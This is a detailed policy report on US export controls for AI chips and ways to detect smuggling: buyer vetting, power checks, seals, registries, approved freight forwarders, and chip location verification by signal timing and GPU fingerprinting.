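The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and which BIS never enforced. It also ended the validated end-user programme for data centres, which let BIS approve an operator in advance instead of licensing each shipment. The general validated end-user programme survives. Avellar and Grunewald note that operators in the data-centre programme had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, while the EAR's ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS could restore the inventory requirement by writing it into individual licences.

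If the November rule had applied in 2024, the sales to OBON in Thailand and the orders that Earthmade allegedly attributed to buyers in Malaysia and Singapore would have needed licences. BIS officials would have examined the end-user documents and could have visited the named sites before anything shipped. They might still have accepted false papers, since BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Smugglers may also move to countries that are not on the list, which BIS can add only after it notices the shift.

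Since July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry has required a permit to export, tranship or move in transit US-origin high-performance AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice. This requirement gives officials legal grounds to stop a shipment, but they still have to find it if the sender declares the servers as something else. In November 2026 the trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A site that imports thousands of GPUs but draws little power has probably not installed them.

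### Terms for selling the H200 to China

The United States now licenses some chip sales to China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) and comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 16,000, while Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed the TPP limit.

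The applicant must certify that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau in total as it ships to customers for use in the United States. The exports must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The Chinese buyer must have physical security and screen its own customers so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The application must also list any remote users that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or that have an ultimate parent in one of them.

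Before export, the chips must be tested in the United States by a laboratory that is headquartered there and has no financial interest in any party to the sale. The laboratory chooses a representative sample from a batch and checks whether the chips' speed, memory and connections match the licence application. This would expose an exporter that shipped a faster chip than its licence allows. The test cannot show who uses the chips after they arrive, so the licence relies heavily on the buyer's own screening for that.

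The January rule favours direct sales. A request to re-export the same H200s from Singapore to Shanghai still faced a presumption of denial, which largely kept foreign resellers out of the licensed trade.

Licensed sales may already be larger than smuggling. Data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported by Reuters show approvals for nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. Some of those chips may not have been delivered, but the number approved is almost twice Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled across 2024 and 2025. Legal supply on that scale could weaken the black market in H100s and H200s. It would do less to reduce smuggling of Blackwell chips, which these licence terms do not cover.

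### Checking a buyer

Most exporters run some know-your-customer check, but it consists largely of collecting documents from the customer that show its name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and finances. Avellar and Grunewald propose a deeper check for orders that raise red flags. Their steps and the warning signs in the criminal cases suggest the following sequence.

The seller first confirms the buyer's identity by checking its legal name, registration number and address against the local company registry, not only against the buyer's own papers. It checks the firm's history just as carefully. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people who had allegedly bought AI chips for China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor. The orders gave the company's real name, but it had no legitimate role in the chip industry.

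Next, the seller identifies the buyer's beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own or control it. The EAR restrict a company according to where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so the seller has to trace the ownership up to that parent. Commercial databases can speed this up, but Harithas warns that they are only as reliable as their data, and that stand-in directors and fabricated accounts can defeat them.

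The seller then screens the buyer, its owners and its directors against government lists. BIS keeps the Entity List, the Denied Persons List of parties barred from US exports, the Unverified List of parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm, and the Military End-User List. The Treasury keeps the sanctions lists. A listed company's subsidiary might not be on any of them. In September 2025 BIS extended some of its restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties, but it soon suspended the change, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) explains. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) reports that the suspension was extended. A majority-owned subsidiary may therefore be free to buy goods that its parent cannot, though a careful seller would still ask why the parent is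 on a list.

A seller should check that the declared use fits the buyer's business, and can ask which models the buyer will train, who its customers are and why it needs this many chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a buyer needs only a believable story to pass. It works better once the seller has the address where the chips will run, because other people can confirm the site's landlord, floor plan and power supply.

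The seller should also find out where the money comes from. In three of the US cases, prosecutors traced payments back to China. Besides the transfers to Hao Global, they found nearly $4 million sent to Janford and about $1 million sent to ALX by a single company. An unfamiliar payer is a reason to ask for the loan agreement, but it does not prove diversion, because many honest buyers use lenders or leasing companies.

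A seller that is satisfied with the buyer can write what it has learned into the contract. Morrison Foerster recommends audit rights, grounds for suspending or ending the deal, and a duty to cooperate with end-use checks. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that the seller file a form with BIS attesting that it screened the customer, verified the owners and resolved any red flags. That would make it harder for the seller to claim later that nobody had asked about these checks. But even a thorough check at the time of sale cannot show what the buyer will do with the chips a year later.

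### Comparing an order with the buyer's power supply

Electricity offers one of the few checks that do not depend on the buyer's honesty. Suppose a company orders 80,000 H100s. According to NVIDIA's specification, a DGX H100 server with eight of these GPUs draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the server. Cooling and electrical losses might add 20%.

- 80,000 GPUs ÷ 8 per server = 10,000 servers
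- 10,000 servers × 10.2 kilowatts = 102 megawatts
- 102 megawatts × 1.2 = about 122 megawatts

Servers rarely all run at full power at once. At 70% of full power, the 80,000 H100s would need about 86 megawatts, and newer Blackwell servers would need more than the H100s. Either way, the buyer needs on the order of 100 megawatts, which requires a substation, a large cooling plant and an agreement with the grid operator. If the buyer's only site has 10 megawatts, it can run about 6,500 of the GPUs at full power, and the seller should ask where the other 73,500 are going.

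Orders of this size are realistic. OBON allegedly spent $2.5 billion, which would have bought about 8,900 H100 servers at the price in the Earthmade case, about $280,000 each. With eight GPUs per server, that would have been about 71,000 GPUs, and running them would have taken roughly 110 megawatts.

NVIDIA's answer, that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and not a warning, has some merit. New cloud companies have to order chips before their buildings are finished, and a rule that they must already have the power would shut most of them out. But a seller can check a growth plan. The buyer can produce a grid connection agreement, a construction contract or a lease in someone else's data centre, and the seller can call the power company or the landlord. The seller can also deliver in instalments, with 6,500 GPUs now and the rest as the new power supply is switched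 on. Morrison Foerster notes that in May 2025 BIS named inadequate power, cooling and space as a sign of possible diversion. A plan with no documents behind it does not resolve this red flag.

The test is weaker for small orders. Earthmade's 27 servers would have needed about a third of a megawatt, which many ordinary data centres could supply. A seller also sees only its own sales, and a site with 100 megawatts may already be full of chips from other suppliers. BIS could notice this more easily, because it could add up the licences and monthly reports for each site.

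### Certifying distributors

Under the checks described so far, each seller vets its own customers. In his 2024 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Harithas proposed that the US government vet the sellers as well. Currently, a firm can generally trade in chips unless the authorities have barred it, and smugglers can set up a new company faster than officials can blacklist the old one. Under the CSIS proposal, distributors would have to be certified in export compliance before selling controlled chips and use preapproved logistics companies.

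Vetting buyers looks manageable at the top of the market. Harithas counted only five official NVIDIA distributors, three authorised server builders and ten authorised resellers in Japan, which then had the company's largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region. These firms typically had strict customer checks already. Checks were weaker among smaller resellers, which sometimes bought the larger firms' surplus stock. Harithas attributes their lapses to a lack of money, trained staff and access to good databases rather than bad intent.

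Those same firms would find certification hardest to afford. Suppose, for illustration, that it cost $100,000 a year in staff time, software and fees. A reseller that sold ten servers a year at $280,000 each would spend 3.6% of its revenue on certification, which might be most of its profit. A distributor with sales of $1 billion would spend 0.01%. Many small resellers would leave the trade. That would give BIS fewer firms to watch, but universities and small companies in poorer countries might lose the only local supplier willing to handle a small order.

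CNAS (2025) recommends a lighter approach, in which chip companies and their distributors strengthen their own checks, demand similar ones from any distributors they sell to, and tell BIS what they have done. This needs no new certifying body and could start sooner. But it leaves enforcement to companies that earn money from each sale, and NVIDIA's record with Megaspeed is not encouraging.

Under a certification programme, a trained seller might have turned Hao Global away, and Hao Global could not lawfully have resold the chips without a certificate. Certification would probably not have stopped the alleged Super Micro scheme, because any such programme would have certified so large a server builder, and the accused included insiders. The proposal best suits sellers who would comply if they knew how.

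The cheapest way to vet a small reseller's customers may be to let the reseller rely on a certified distributor's checks. The reseller would then not need its own databases or compliance staff. But it would have to give the distributor its customer's name, and many resellers would hesitate to do that because the distributor could take the customer for itself.

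## Identifying, sealing and recording hardware in transit

A seller can no longer observe the goods once a forwarder collects them, even if it vetted the buyer carefully. Location checks over a network don't work during transit because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, a chip in a box cannot respond to a landmark server. Until someone installs the hardware, the chain of custody depends on identity numbers, seals and records made at each handover.

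### From the factory to the rack

Suppose a server builder in California has a licence to send 64 servers, each with eight H100s, to a distributor in Singapore. The distributor will keep four as spares and send 60 to a data centre in Malaysia. A complete set of records would look like this:

| Handover | Record | Who signs | Compared with | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Serial number and device key of each GPU, plus the other main parts | Server builder | The GPU maker's list of chips sold to that builder | A GPU that the maker sold to someone else |
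| Builder to forwarder | Server, box and seal numbers, and weights | Both | Licence and purchase order | 66 boxes against a licence for 64 servers |
| Export filing | Parties, goods, quantity and export classification | Exporter or its forwarder | Licence, invoice and end-use statement | A code for uncontrolled computers on H100 servers |
| Forwarder to distributor | Time, place, seal number and seal condition | Both | A packing list that the builder sent separately | A new seal number, or a box 20 kilograms lighter |
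| Distributor to data centre | Serial numbers of the servers sent on | Both | The distributor's receiving log | 60 numbers on one list and 59 on the other |
| Installation | Signed reply from each GPU, and its rack position | Data-centre operator | The builder's signed parts list | Seven GPUs reply where the list has eight |

Exporters already produce most of the shipping papers. The exporter or its forwarder files the shipment's details electronically before departure and receives a transaction number as proof. BIS, the customs service and the Census Bureau can see the filing, but the public cannot.

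Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips by comparing the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. They think language models could do much of the reading, but they rate the method's effectiveness as low because documents can be forged. It works best when the records come from independent parties. A smuggler who writes a false invoice may have no control over the carrier's tracking data, and a packing list that travels inside the box is weaker evidence than a copy the builder emails to the recipient.

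### Labels, radio tags and device keys

A printed serial number is cheap and quick to scan, but it identifies only the label, as the Super Micro replicas allegedly showed. A radio tag is a small chip with an antenna that sends a number to a nearby reader, so warehouse staff can count a whole pallet without opening the boxes. Some tags also contain a secret key, which makes them hard to copy. But the reader detects only the tag, so it would record the same number if someone had moved the tag to an empty box.

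Attestation identifies the chip itself, but someone has to unpack the server, connect it and switch it on. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest screening with serial numbers and confirming with attestation. In the example, the distributor's staff could scan all 64 labels and power up a few servers chosen at random.

### Signed lists of a server's parts

A server contains GPUs and many other parts, and someone can remove a few without changing how the machine looks from outside. A *platform certificate* is a signed file that lists a machine's parts and can give each one's manufacturer, model and serial number. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the standard for these certificates, and the latest version is *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2026).

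The certificate depends on a security chip on the motherboard, called a trusted platform module (TPM), which has its own device key. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (2024), the TPM's manufacturer signs a certificate for the key, and the server's manufacturer signs the parts list, which refers to that key. If someone presents the list with a different machine, that machine's key will not match the one the list refers to.

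The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a prototype with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and other companies. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, describe how it works on a Dell server:

1. After assembly, the factory records the server's parts. The server creates a key inside its management controller, and Dell signs a certificate containing the record.
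2. On delivery, the customer runs a program that checks Dell's signature.
3. The program challenges the server to prove that it holds the matching private key.
4. If both checks succeed, the program takes an inventory and compares it with the certificate.
5. If a part has gone or changed, the program reports a "Mismatch" and logs what it expected and what it found.

The program needs no internet connection, so a distributor could run it in a warehouse. The NIST team recommends keeping a new machine on an isolated network until it passes.

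In tests on Intel's version, the team gave the program a parts file from another machine and then the wrong certificate, and it rejected both. These were demonstrations and did not include attacks by skilled opponents. They also used general-purpose servers rather than the eight-GPU machines that smugglers want.

Legitimate repairs also cause mismatches, because a server with a replaced GPU no longer matches its factory list. The standard handles this with a *delta certificate*, a signed record of a change that refers to the original certificate. The Trusted Computing Group intends it for system integrators, resellers and others who alter a machine after it leaves the manufacturer. In the NIST project, the owner generally issued it, but for servers Dell's technicians recorded the change and Dell signed a new certificate. Dell's approach suits export control better, because a reseller that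 can sign its own changes could remove two GPUs from an eight-GPU server and certify it with six. The delta certificate would still show that two had been removed.

A platform certificate is also tied to the motherboard's TPM, not to the GPUs, so the inventory may rely on serial numbers that the parts merely report. A stronger check requires each part to prove its identity. Seagate's hard drives did this in the NIST project by signing a fresh challenge with their own keys. A design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, applies the same idea across a server. The server identifies its devices, collects measurements of their software and checks each device's certificate and signature. It then accepts the device or selects a remedy. A substitute GPU would fail this check even if it reported the expected serial number.

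### How seals work

Seals are meant to show whether someone has opened the container while the server is off, so they do not have to keep anyone out.

Mechanical seals include plastic straps, cables and metal bolts. They carry a number and close in one direction, so opening the door should mean breaking the seal. An adhesive seal is a label placed across a seam. It should tear or leave a pattern when someone peels it off. Electronic seals monitor a component, such as a loop of wire or optical fibre, and record when it breaks. Some also send an alert. An inspector has to compare any seal's number and condition with the sender's record.

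ISO 17712, the international standard for mechanical seals on freight containers, classifies seals as indicative, security or high security according to how much force they withstand when a laboratory pulls, cuts, bends and strikes them. The US customs service's trusted-trader programme requires high-security seals on containers bound for the United States. The 2013 edition of the standard also covers evidence of tampering, but a high-security rating mainly shows that a seal is strong enough to delay a thief, not that it will reveal whether someone has opened the container and closed it again. The standard is also of limited use for servers that travel by air in individual crates, which are usually sealed with tape and labels.

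### How reliably seals reveal opening

The best-known research on seals comes from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, both US national laboratories. In this research, defeating a seal means getting past it without leaving evidence that the user's inspection would find. Johnston and Garcia report in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that the team studied 94 seals, most in widespread use, and learned how to defeat all of them. The sample included electronic seals and some developed by the US government. The team later reached 244 seals studied in detail, according to Argonne's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

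Los Alamos National Laboratory found that defeating a seal took four minutes on average, with times ranging from three seconds to two hours. More expensive seals took little longer to defeat, with each extra dollar of price adding less than a second on average. The people defeating the seals were specialists who had practised, and an opportunistic thief would probably do worse, but someone diverting servers worth $280,000 each could justify spending time on practice.

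*New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) argues that conventional seals are vulnerable because they must store the evidence of opening until an inspector arrives, which gives someone time to hide or remove it. The paper proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information from the moment they are closed and erase it when someone opens them, so an intruder would have to recreate the secret instead of hiding damage.

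Johnston (2006), in *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*, advises that no seal is best for every purpose and that any seal can be defeated. The choice depends on the likely adversary, the container and its door, and the staff and their training, among other things. Manufacturers and users typically overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

Since more expensive seals are so little better, the money is better spent on inspection. The team advises training inspectors on the particular seal they will see, using tampered examples, and having them compare each seal with an unused one. The sender should also give the recipient the seal numbers separately, lock up unused seals and destroy old ones.

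A seal that was intact in California but broken in Singapore narrows down where the loss happened. It doesn't protect against a dishonest recipient, who is entitled to open the box. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China after the buyer had taken delivery, so even a perfect seal would not have prevented the diversion.

US agencies have also secretly put location trackers in some high-risk shipments, including Dell and Super Micro servers, according to Outlook Business' *US Embeds Location Trackers in AI Chip Shipments to Curb Illegal Diversions*. A tracker can keep reporting the goods' location after delivery, but only while it stays with them.

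### A central registry

If each company keeps its own records, a mismatch is found only when someone compares them. A central chip registry would hold the serial number, owner and location of every controlled chip, and each seller and buyer would report to it. *AI chip smuggling into China*, an early report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommended such a registry. CNAS suggested in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require notifications about controlled chips, which could supply some of the data. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run the registry and would ideally include re-exports, though some foreign governments and resellers may not cooperate.

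*Reconciliation*, the comparison of entries that ought to agree, is what makes a registry useful. Here is a ledger for the shipment of 64 servers, with simplified serial numbers:

| Entry | Reported by | Servers | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped | Server builder | 64 | 1–64 |
| Received | Distributor | 64 | 1–64 |
| Kept as spares | Distributor | 4 | 61–64 |
| Received | Data centre | 60 | 1–60 |
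| Installed | Data centre | 55 | 1–54 and 90 |
| Still in boxes | Data centre | 3 | 55–57 |

The data centre received 60 servers and can account for 58, so a count finds two missing. Checking the serial numbers reveals that three are missing (58, 59 and 60) and that server 90, which the builder never sent to this customer, has replaced one of them. A central registry could show which buyer was supposed to have server 90, which neither company's own records would reveal, and that buyer may be short of a machine as well.

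A gap might be a clerical error or a late entry, so BIS would need to set a deadline for explanations before it opened an investigation. A ledger that balances does not prove that the servers were installed, because the data centre could falsely report all 60 as installed and nothing in the table would reveal this until someone visited the site or used attestation to check the GPUs. The ledger also needs separate entries for GPUs, because someone could remove the chips and leave the server in its rack.

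Harithas prefers tracking shipments to registering chips, partly because of privacy. In 1999 Intel put a readable serial number in its Pentium III processors. After a backlash, it offered a way to disable the number and dropped it from later models. The privacy objection seems weaker for data-centre GPUs, which belong to companies and already have serial numbers. A commercial objection is harder to dismiss, since the registry would show how much computing power every cloud provider has and where.

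### What medicine tracing shows about the timetable

The United States already has a system for tracing prescription medicines, which pass through many intermediaries. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), which became law in November 2013, requires manufacturers to mark each package of most of these medicines with a product code, a unique serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, both as text and in a two-dimensional barcode.

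The law's check on returned medicine before resale would suit surplus chips well. When a pharmacy returns unsold medicine, the wholesaler must verify the serial number with the manufacturer before reselling the package. In practice, the wholesaler scans the barcode, and an electronic service sends the query to the manufacturer's database. The manufacturer has 24 hours to reply. If the number is not genuine, the wholesaler must set the package aside and investigate.

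A chip distributor could do the same before it resold another firm's surplus H100s. A fake package with a copied number can pass the medicine check because the number is real. A chip is harder to fake this way because copying its label does not copy its device key.

The medicine system took more than a decade to introduce. Manufacturers were supposed to add serial numbers by November 2017, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement by a year. Electronic tracing of individual packages was due in November 2023. The FDA first allowed an extra year, then set staggered deadlines in 2025 for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies, and a November 2026 deadline for small pharmacies.

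A chip registry could be quicker to set up than the drug-tracing system under the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA). It would cover millions of items instead of billions, from a handful of designers, and the items already have serial numbers. But the DSCSA governs licensed firms inside one country, whereas diverted chips often change hands abroad. The US system also has no central database, so the FDA traces a package by asking firms for their records. The European Union's system, in operation since 2019, is closer to a chip registry. Manufacturers upload serial numbers to linked databases and pharmacies mark each package as dispensed, so a second package with the same number triggers an alert.

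### What a blockchain would add

Some tracing schemes store their records on a blockchain, a ledger of which many parties hold identical copies. Each block of entries contains a hash of the previous block, so if someone alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match and the other parties can detect the change.

This helps when the parties do not trust anyone to keep the records, so two governments that shared a chip registry might want it. BIS could get most of the benefit more simply by requiring digital signatures on entries and giving each company a signed copy of what it reported.

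Neither method corrects a false entry. If an operator records a replica as a working server, the blockchain preserves that false statement and the signatures of everyone who relied on it. Testing the hardware while it is powered on, before each entry, would help more than changing how companies store the entries.

### Approved freight companies

The buyer often chooses the freight forwarder, and the server builder may have no contract with it. Harithas proposes requiring buyers of controlled chips to use only pre-approved freight companies, and to name the company at the point of sale or lose the order. Approval would depend on a five-year incident record, package-screening technology, staff training, background checks, sound finances, accurate paperwork, direct routes and past cooperation with customs. Each shipment would have a digital waybill with a unique code, and customs officers could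 sign the waybill at every checkpoint.

Freight companies would also report to BIS every month on any consignment that had not arrived within a set period of two to four weeks. With a four-week limit and monthly reports, BIS might not hear about a missing shipment for about two months. An automatic alert on the due date would be better, especially for air freight that should arrive within days.

To make the scheme attractive, Harithas proposes giving distributors a share of the waybill fees and offering faster customs clearance to freight companies that accept BIS audits. He concedes that determined smugglers would try to forge waybills or use private couriers. The scheme would also record a shipment to a dishonest buyer as a successful delivery.

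Approving freight forwarders might not catch diversion, as the case of Apex Logistics, a large Singapore-based forwarder, illustrates. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that BIS was investigating whether Apex had carried Super Micro servers in breach of US export rules. Business Standard's *US probes Singapore-based Apex Logistics over alleged Nvidia chip smuggling* relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who describe a suspected route from Taiwan to the United States, on to another Asian destination, then to Hong Kong and by road into mainland China. The investigation concerns the leg from the United States to Southeast Asia.

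BIS is examining 47 shipments from 2024. According to a person familiar with the company's response, two Apex employees labelled each one with a code meaning that US export controls did not apply. Both left shortly after Apex heard about the investigation. The number of servers involved is unclear. Prosecutors in other cases have described shipments of 50 to 60 servers, and 47 shipments of that size would contain 2,350 to 2,820.

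Apex says it is cooperating and committed to complying with the rules. It acknowledges that some of the equipment may have ended up in prohibited locations, and it has reportedly tightened its procedures since the inquiry began. Its Swiss parent, Kuehne+Nagel, bought a majority stake in 2021 and the rest in October 2025, according to The Business Times' *Singapore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling*. A forwarder of that size and ownership would probably have met most of Harithas's criteria.

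Any action against Apex could be the first against a transport company for taking part in the illegal chip trade. Forwarders have faced penalties under other rules. Legal 500's *U.S. Government Continues To Signal Sanctions Enforcement As A Priority* (2026) reports that Pegasus Worldwide Logistics agreed in October 2026 to pay $175,015 over sanctions violations unrelated to chips. The payment is less than the price of one H100 server.

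If the account of the labelling is right, the export codes were not properly checked against the goods. Apex relied on codes from its customers and the two employees, so it did not know exactly how many restricted servers it was moving. A program that compared the model number on each invoice with a list of controlled servers could have flagged the wrong code, provided the invoice was accurate. To guard against a false invoice, the server builder could send the model and serial numbers directly to BIS, which could compare them with the forwarder's export filing before the shipment left the country.

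## Verifying the location of installed chips

A remote computer can check roughly where an installed chip is if the chip is connected to a network. Of the methods Avellar and Grunewald survey, this is the only one they rate as both highly effective and non-invasive.

### How a timed reply limits distance

The test adds a clock to attestation:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts its clock.
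2. The chip signs the number and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops its clock when the reply arrives and verifies the signature.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks repeat the test. The chip must be in the area where all their circles overlap.
6. A checker compares that area with the site named in the licence or in a chip registry.

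Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If v is this speed and t is the time between the challenge and the reply, the signal can have covered a distance of at most v × t. It had to go out and come back, so the distance d to the chip is at most half of that:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

For a reply that takes one millisecond, the maximum distance is 200,000 × 0.001 ÷ 2 = 100 km. Each further millisecond raises the maximum by another 100 km.

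Suppose a licence places a chip in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from the chip in 8 milliseconds. The chip is then within 800 km. It can't be in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled by radio, at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, the chip would be within 1,200 km. Erich Grunewald writes in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

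That reply does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur and much of Sumatra are also within 800 km. More landmarks can narrow the area. Suppose the Singapore landmark gets a reply in 2.5 milliseconds and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away, gets one in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 250 km of Singapore and 200 km of Kuala Lumpur. The two circles overlap in an area about 140 km by 320 km, mostly in southern Malaysia. Singapore is outside that area, so the chip has left the country named in its licence.

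A slow reply proves much less. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the landmark, so it could be in Hainan or right next to the landmark. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and slow signing all add time, and an operator can add more on purpose. A checker could therefore almost never use a slow reply to prove that a chip is in China. But it can require the operator to prove that the chip is in Malaysia, and treat a slow reply as grounds for a site visit. This works only if there is a landmark near the approved site, because even an honest operator cannot reply in under 10 milliseconds if the closest landmark is 1,000 km away.

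### Accuracy and cost

Measurements of rented GPUs show that the precision of a location check depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a certificate that lets cloud customers check what they are renting and where it is. In one test, the provider gave the GPU's location as Sofia, Bulgaria. The tightest distance limit from timings to 30 public servers was 3,168 km, which ruled out Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik.

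They did much better with a B200 by using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices at recorded positions. Of the 169 devices that got a response, they discarded one because its reported time was physically impossible for its recorded position. Using the other 168, they placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km away. For an older V100, the limit from the nearest device was 298 km, and the researchers could place the chip only to within 270 km.

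These tests timed the server's network connection, not a reply signed by the GPU. The certificate combines that timing with a separate fingerprint of the GPU. This ties the chip to the location less firmly than having the GPU sign the challenge would, but the method is still useful to a customer whose provider offers no attestation.

Other accuracy figures are similar. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a think-tank paper in favour of location checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) and calls the method almost perfect at identifying the country. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not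 to reliably tell Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. Under the November 2026 rule, moving chips between Singapore and Johor generally requires a licence.

The foundation reports that a small team of data-centre security specialists has demonstrated the timing method on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary, but it shows that the method doesn't need a new chip. The manufacturer would have to update the firmware, the software built into the device. A former Intel firmware engineer guesses in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that this would not be much work.

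Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. With 500, each would cost $5,000 to $25,000 a year to run. The highest annual estimate for the whole network is only about the price of 45 H100 servers in the Earthmade case. Following up on chips that fail to reply may cost more than running the landmarks.

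### Chips that do not reply

The test misses chips that are in storage, in transit or in a data centre with no outside connection. Megaspeed's missing GPUs would not have replied to it, whether they were in China or still in a warehouse. A checker therefore needs a list of every chip that should be replying, and a date by which each new chip must start to reply. Without that date, an operator could keep saying that its servers were waiting for installation.

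A skilled person with physical access to a chip might extract its device key, and another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Network interference can also distort the timings, and a landmark that an adversary controls is unreliable. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near countries with a high diversion risk. These measures would make evasion harder but not impossible.

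How much this matters depends on the smuggler. Most of the schemes that US prosecutors describe relied on false papers, straw buyers and relabelled boxes. Those methods would not make a chip in Shenzhen reply to a landmark in Singapore quickly enough to seem to be there. But a government that wanted to hide a large cluster could hire specialists to attack the keys or the network.

A location test also can't detect the diversion of rented compute, because the chips stay where they should be.

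### Recognising a GPU without its key

A fingerprint based on a chip's physical irregularities might solve the problem of stolen keys. No two GPUs are exactly alike, and the small differences affect how quickly their parts respond. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, May 2026) proposes measuring these differences before sale and checking them again later.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the value it finds, which shows when it got its turn. The order varies from one GPU to another, and after many rounds the recorded values form a fingerprint. The checker also sends a seed, a number that changes the delays in the race and which threads take part. The same GPU gives a different fingerprint for each seed, so an operator cannot reuse an old answer.

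The researchers rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU for each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the reference set and tried to match the remaining two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. In another test, of eight GPUs with 16 seeds, the fingerprints for different seeds were clearly distinct.

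The researchers have not shown that the method works on a large fleet. If the 1.2% error rate for single runs stayed the same, one round of checks on 100,000 GPUs would misidentify about 1,200, and the rate could rise because more GPUs would have similar fingerprints. The accuracy test also included the right GPU among the possible answers every time, but a real checker has to recognise when a fingerprint matches none of the GPUs on its list.

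It is also unclear whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, is moved or runs at a different temperature. Alpay and Alpay found that a different kind of fingerprint hardly changed during six hours of full load on one GPU. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because six hours is a small part of a chip's working life and they compared fingerprints between different GPU models, which are easier to tell apart than 24 H200s.

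Combining the fingerprint with a timing test may be the hardest part. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the checker has to subtract this time from the total to find how long the signal travelled. A 1% uncertainty in the run time is 29 milliseconds, which makes the distance uncertain by 2,900 km. The method would also fail if someone could run the program faster than expected, or simulate the GPU well enough to predict its answers. Tee and Happel call for repeated attempts to break the method before anyone relies on it.

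Registration would also take time, because the checker can use each seed only once. A weekly check for five years would need 260 seeds. With eight reference runs per seed, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would spend about 1.7 hours registering each GPU before selling it. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful as an occasional second check on a chip's identity than as a replacement for the key.

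### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. The company introduced it in 2025 as an optional service and made it generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on the customer's servers, reads operating data without changing anything and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The service also uses network delays to assess whether the chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

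On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software, so that they could verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025.

The announcement left out many details that would determine whether the requirement works. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a customer that refuses. It is also unclear whether BIS will see any of the data outside an audit.

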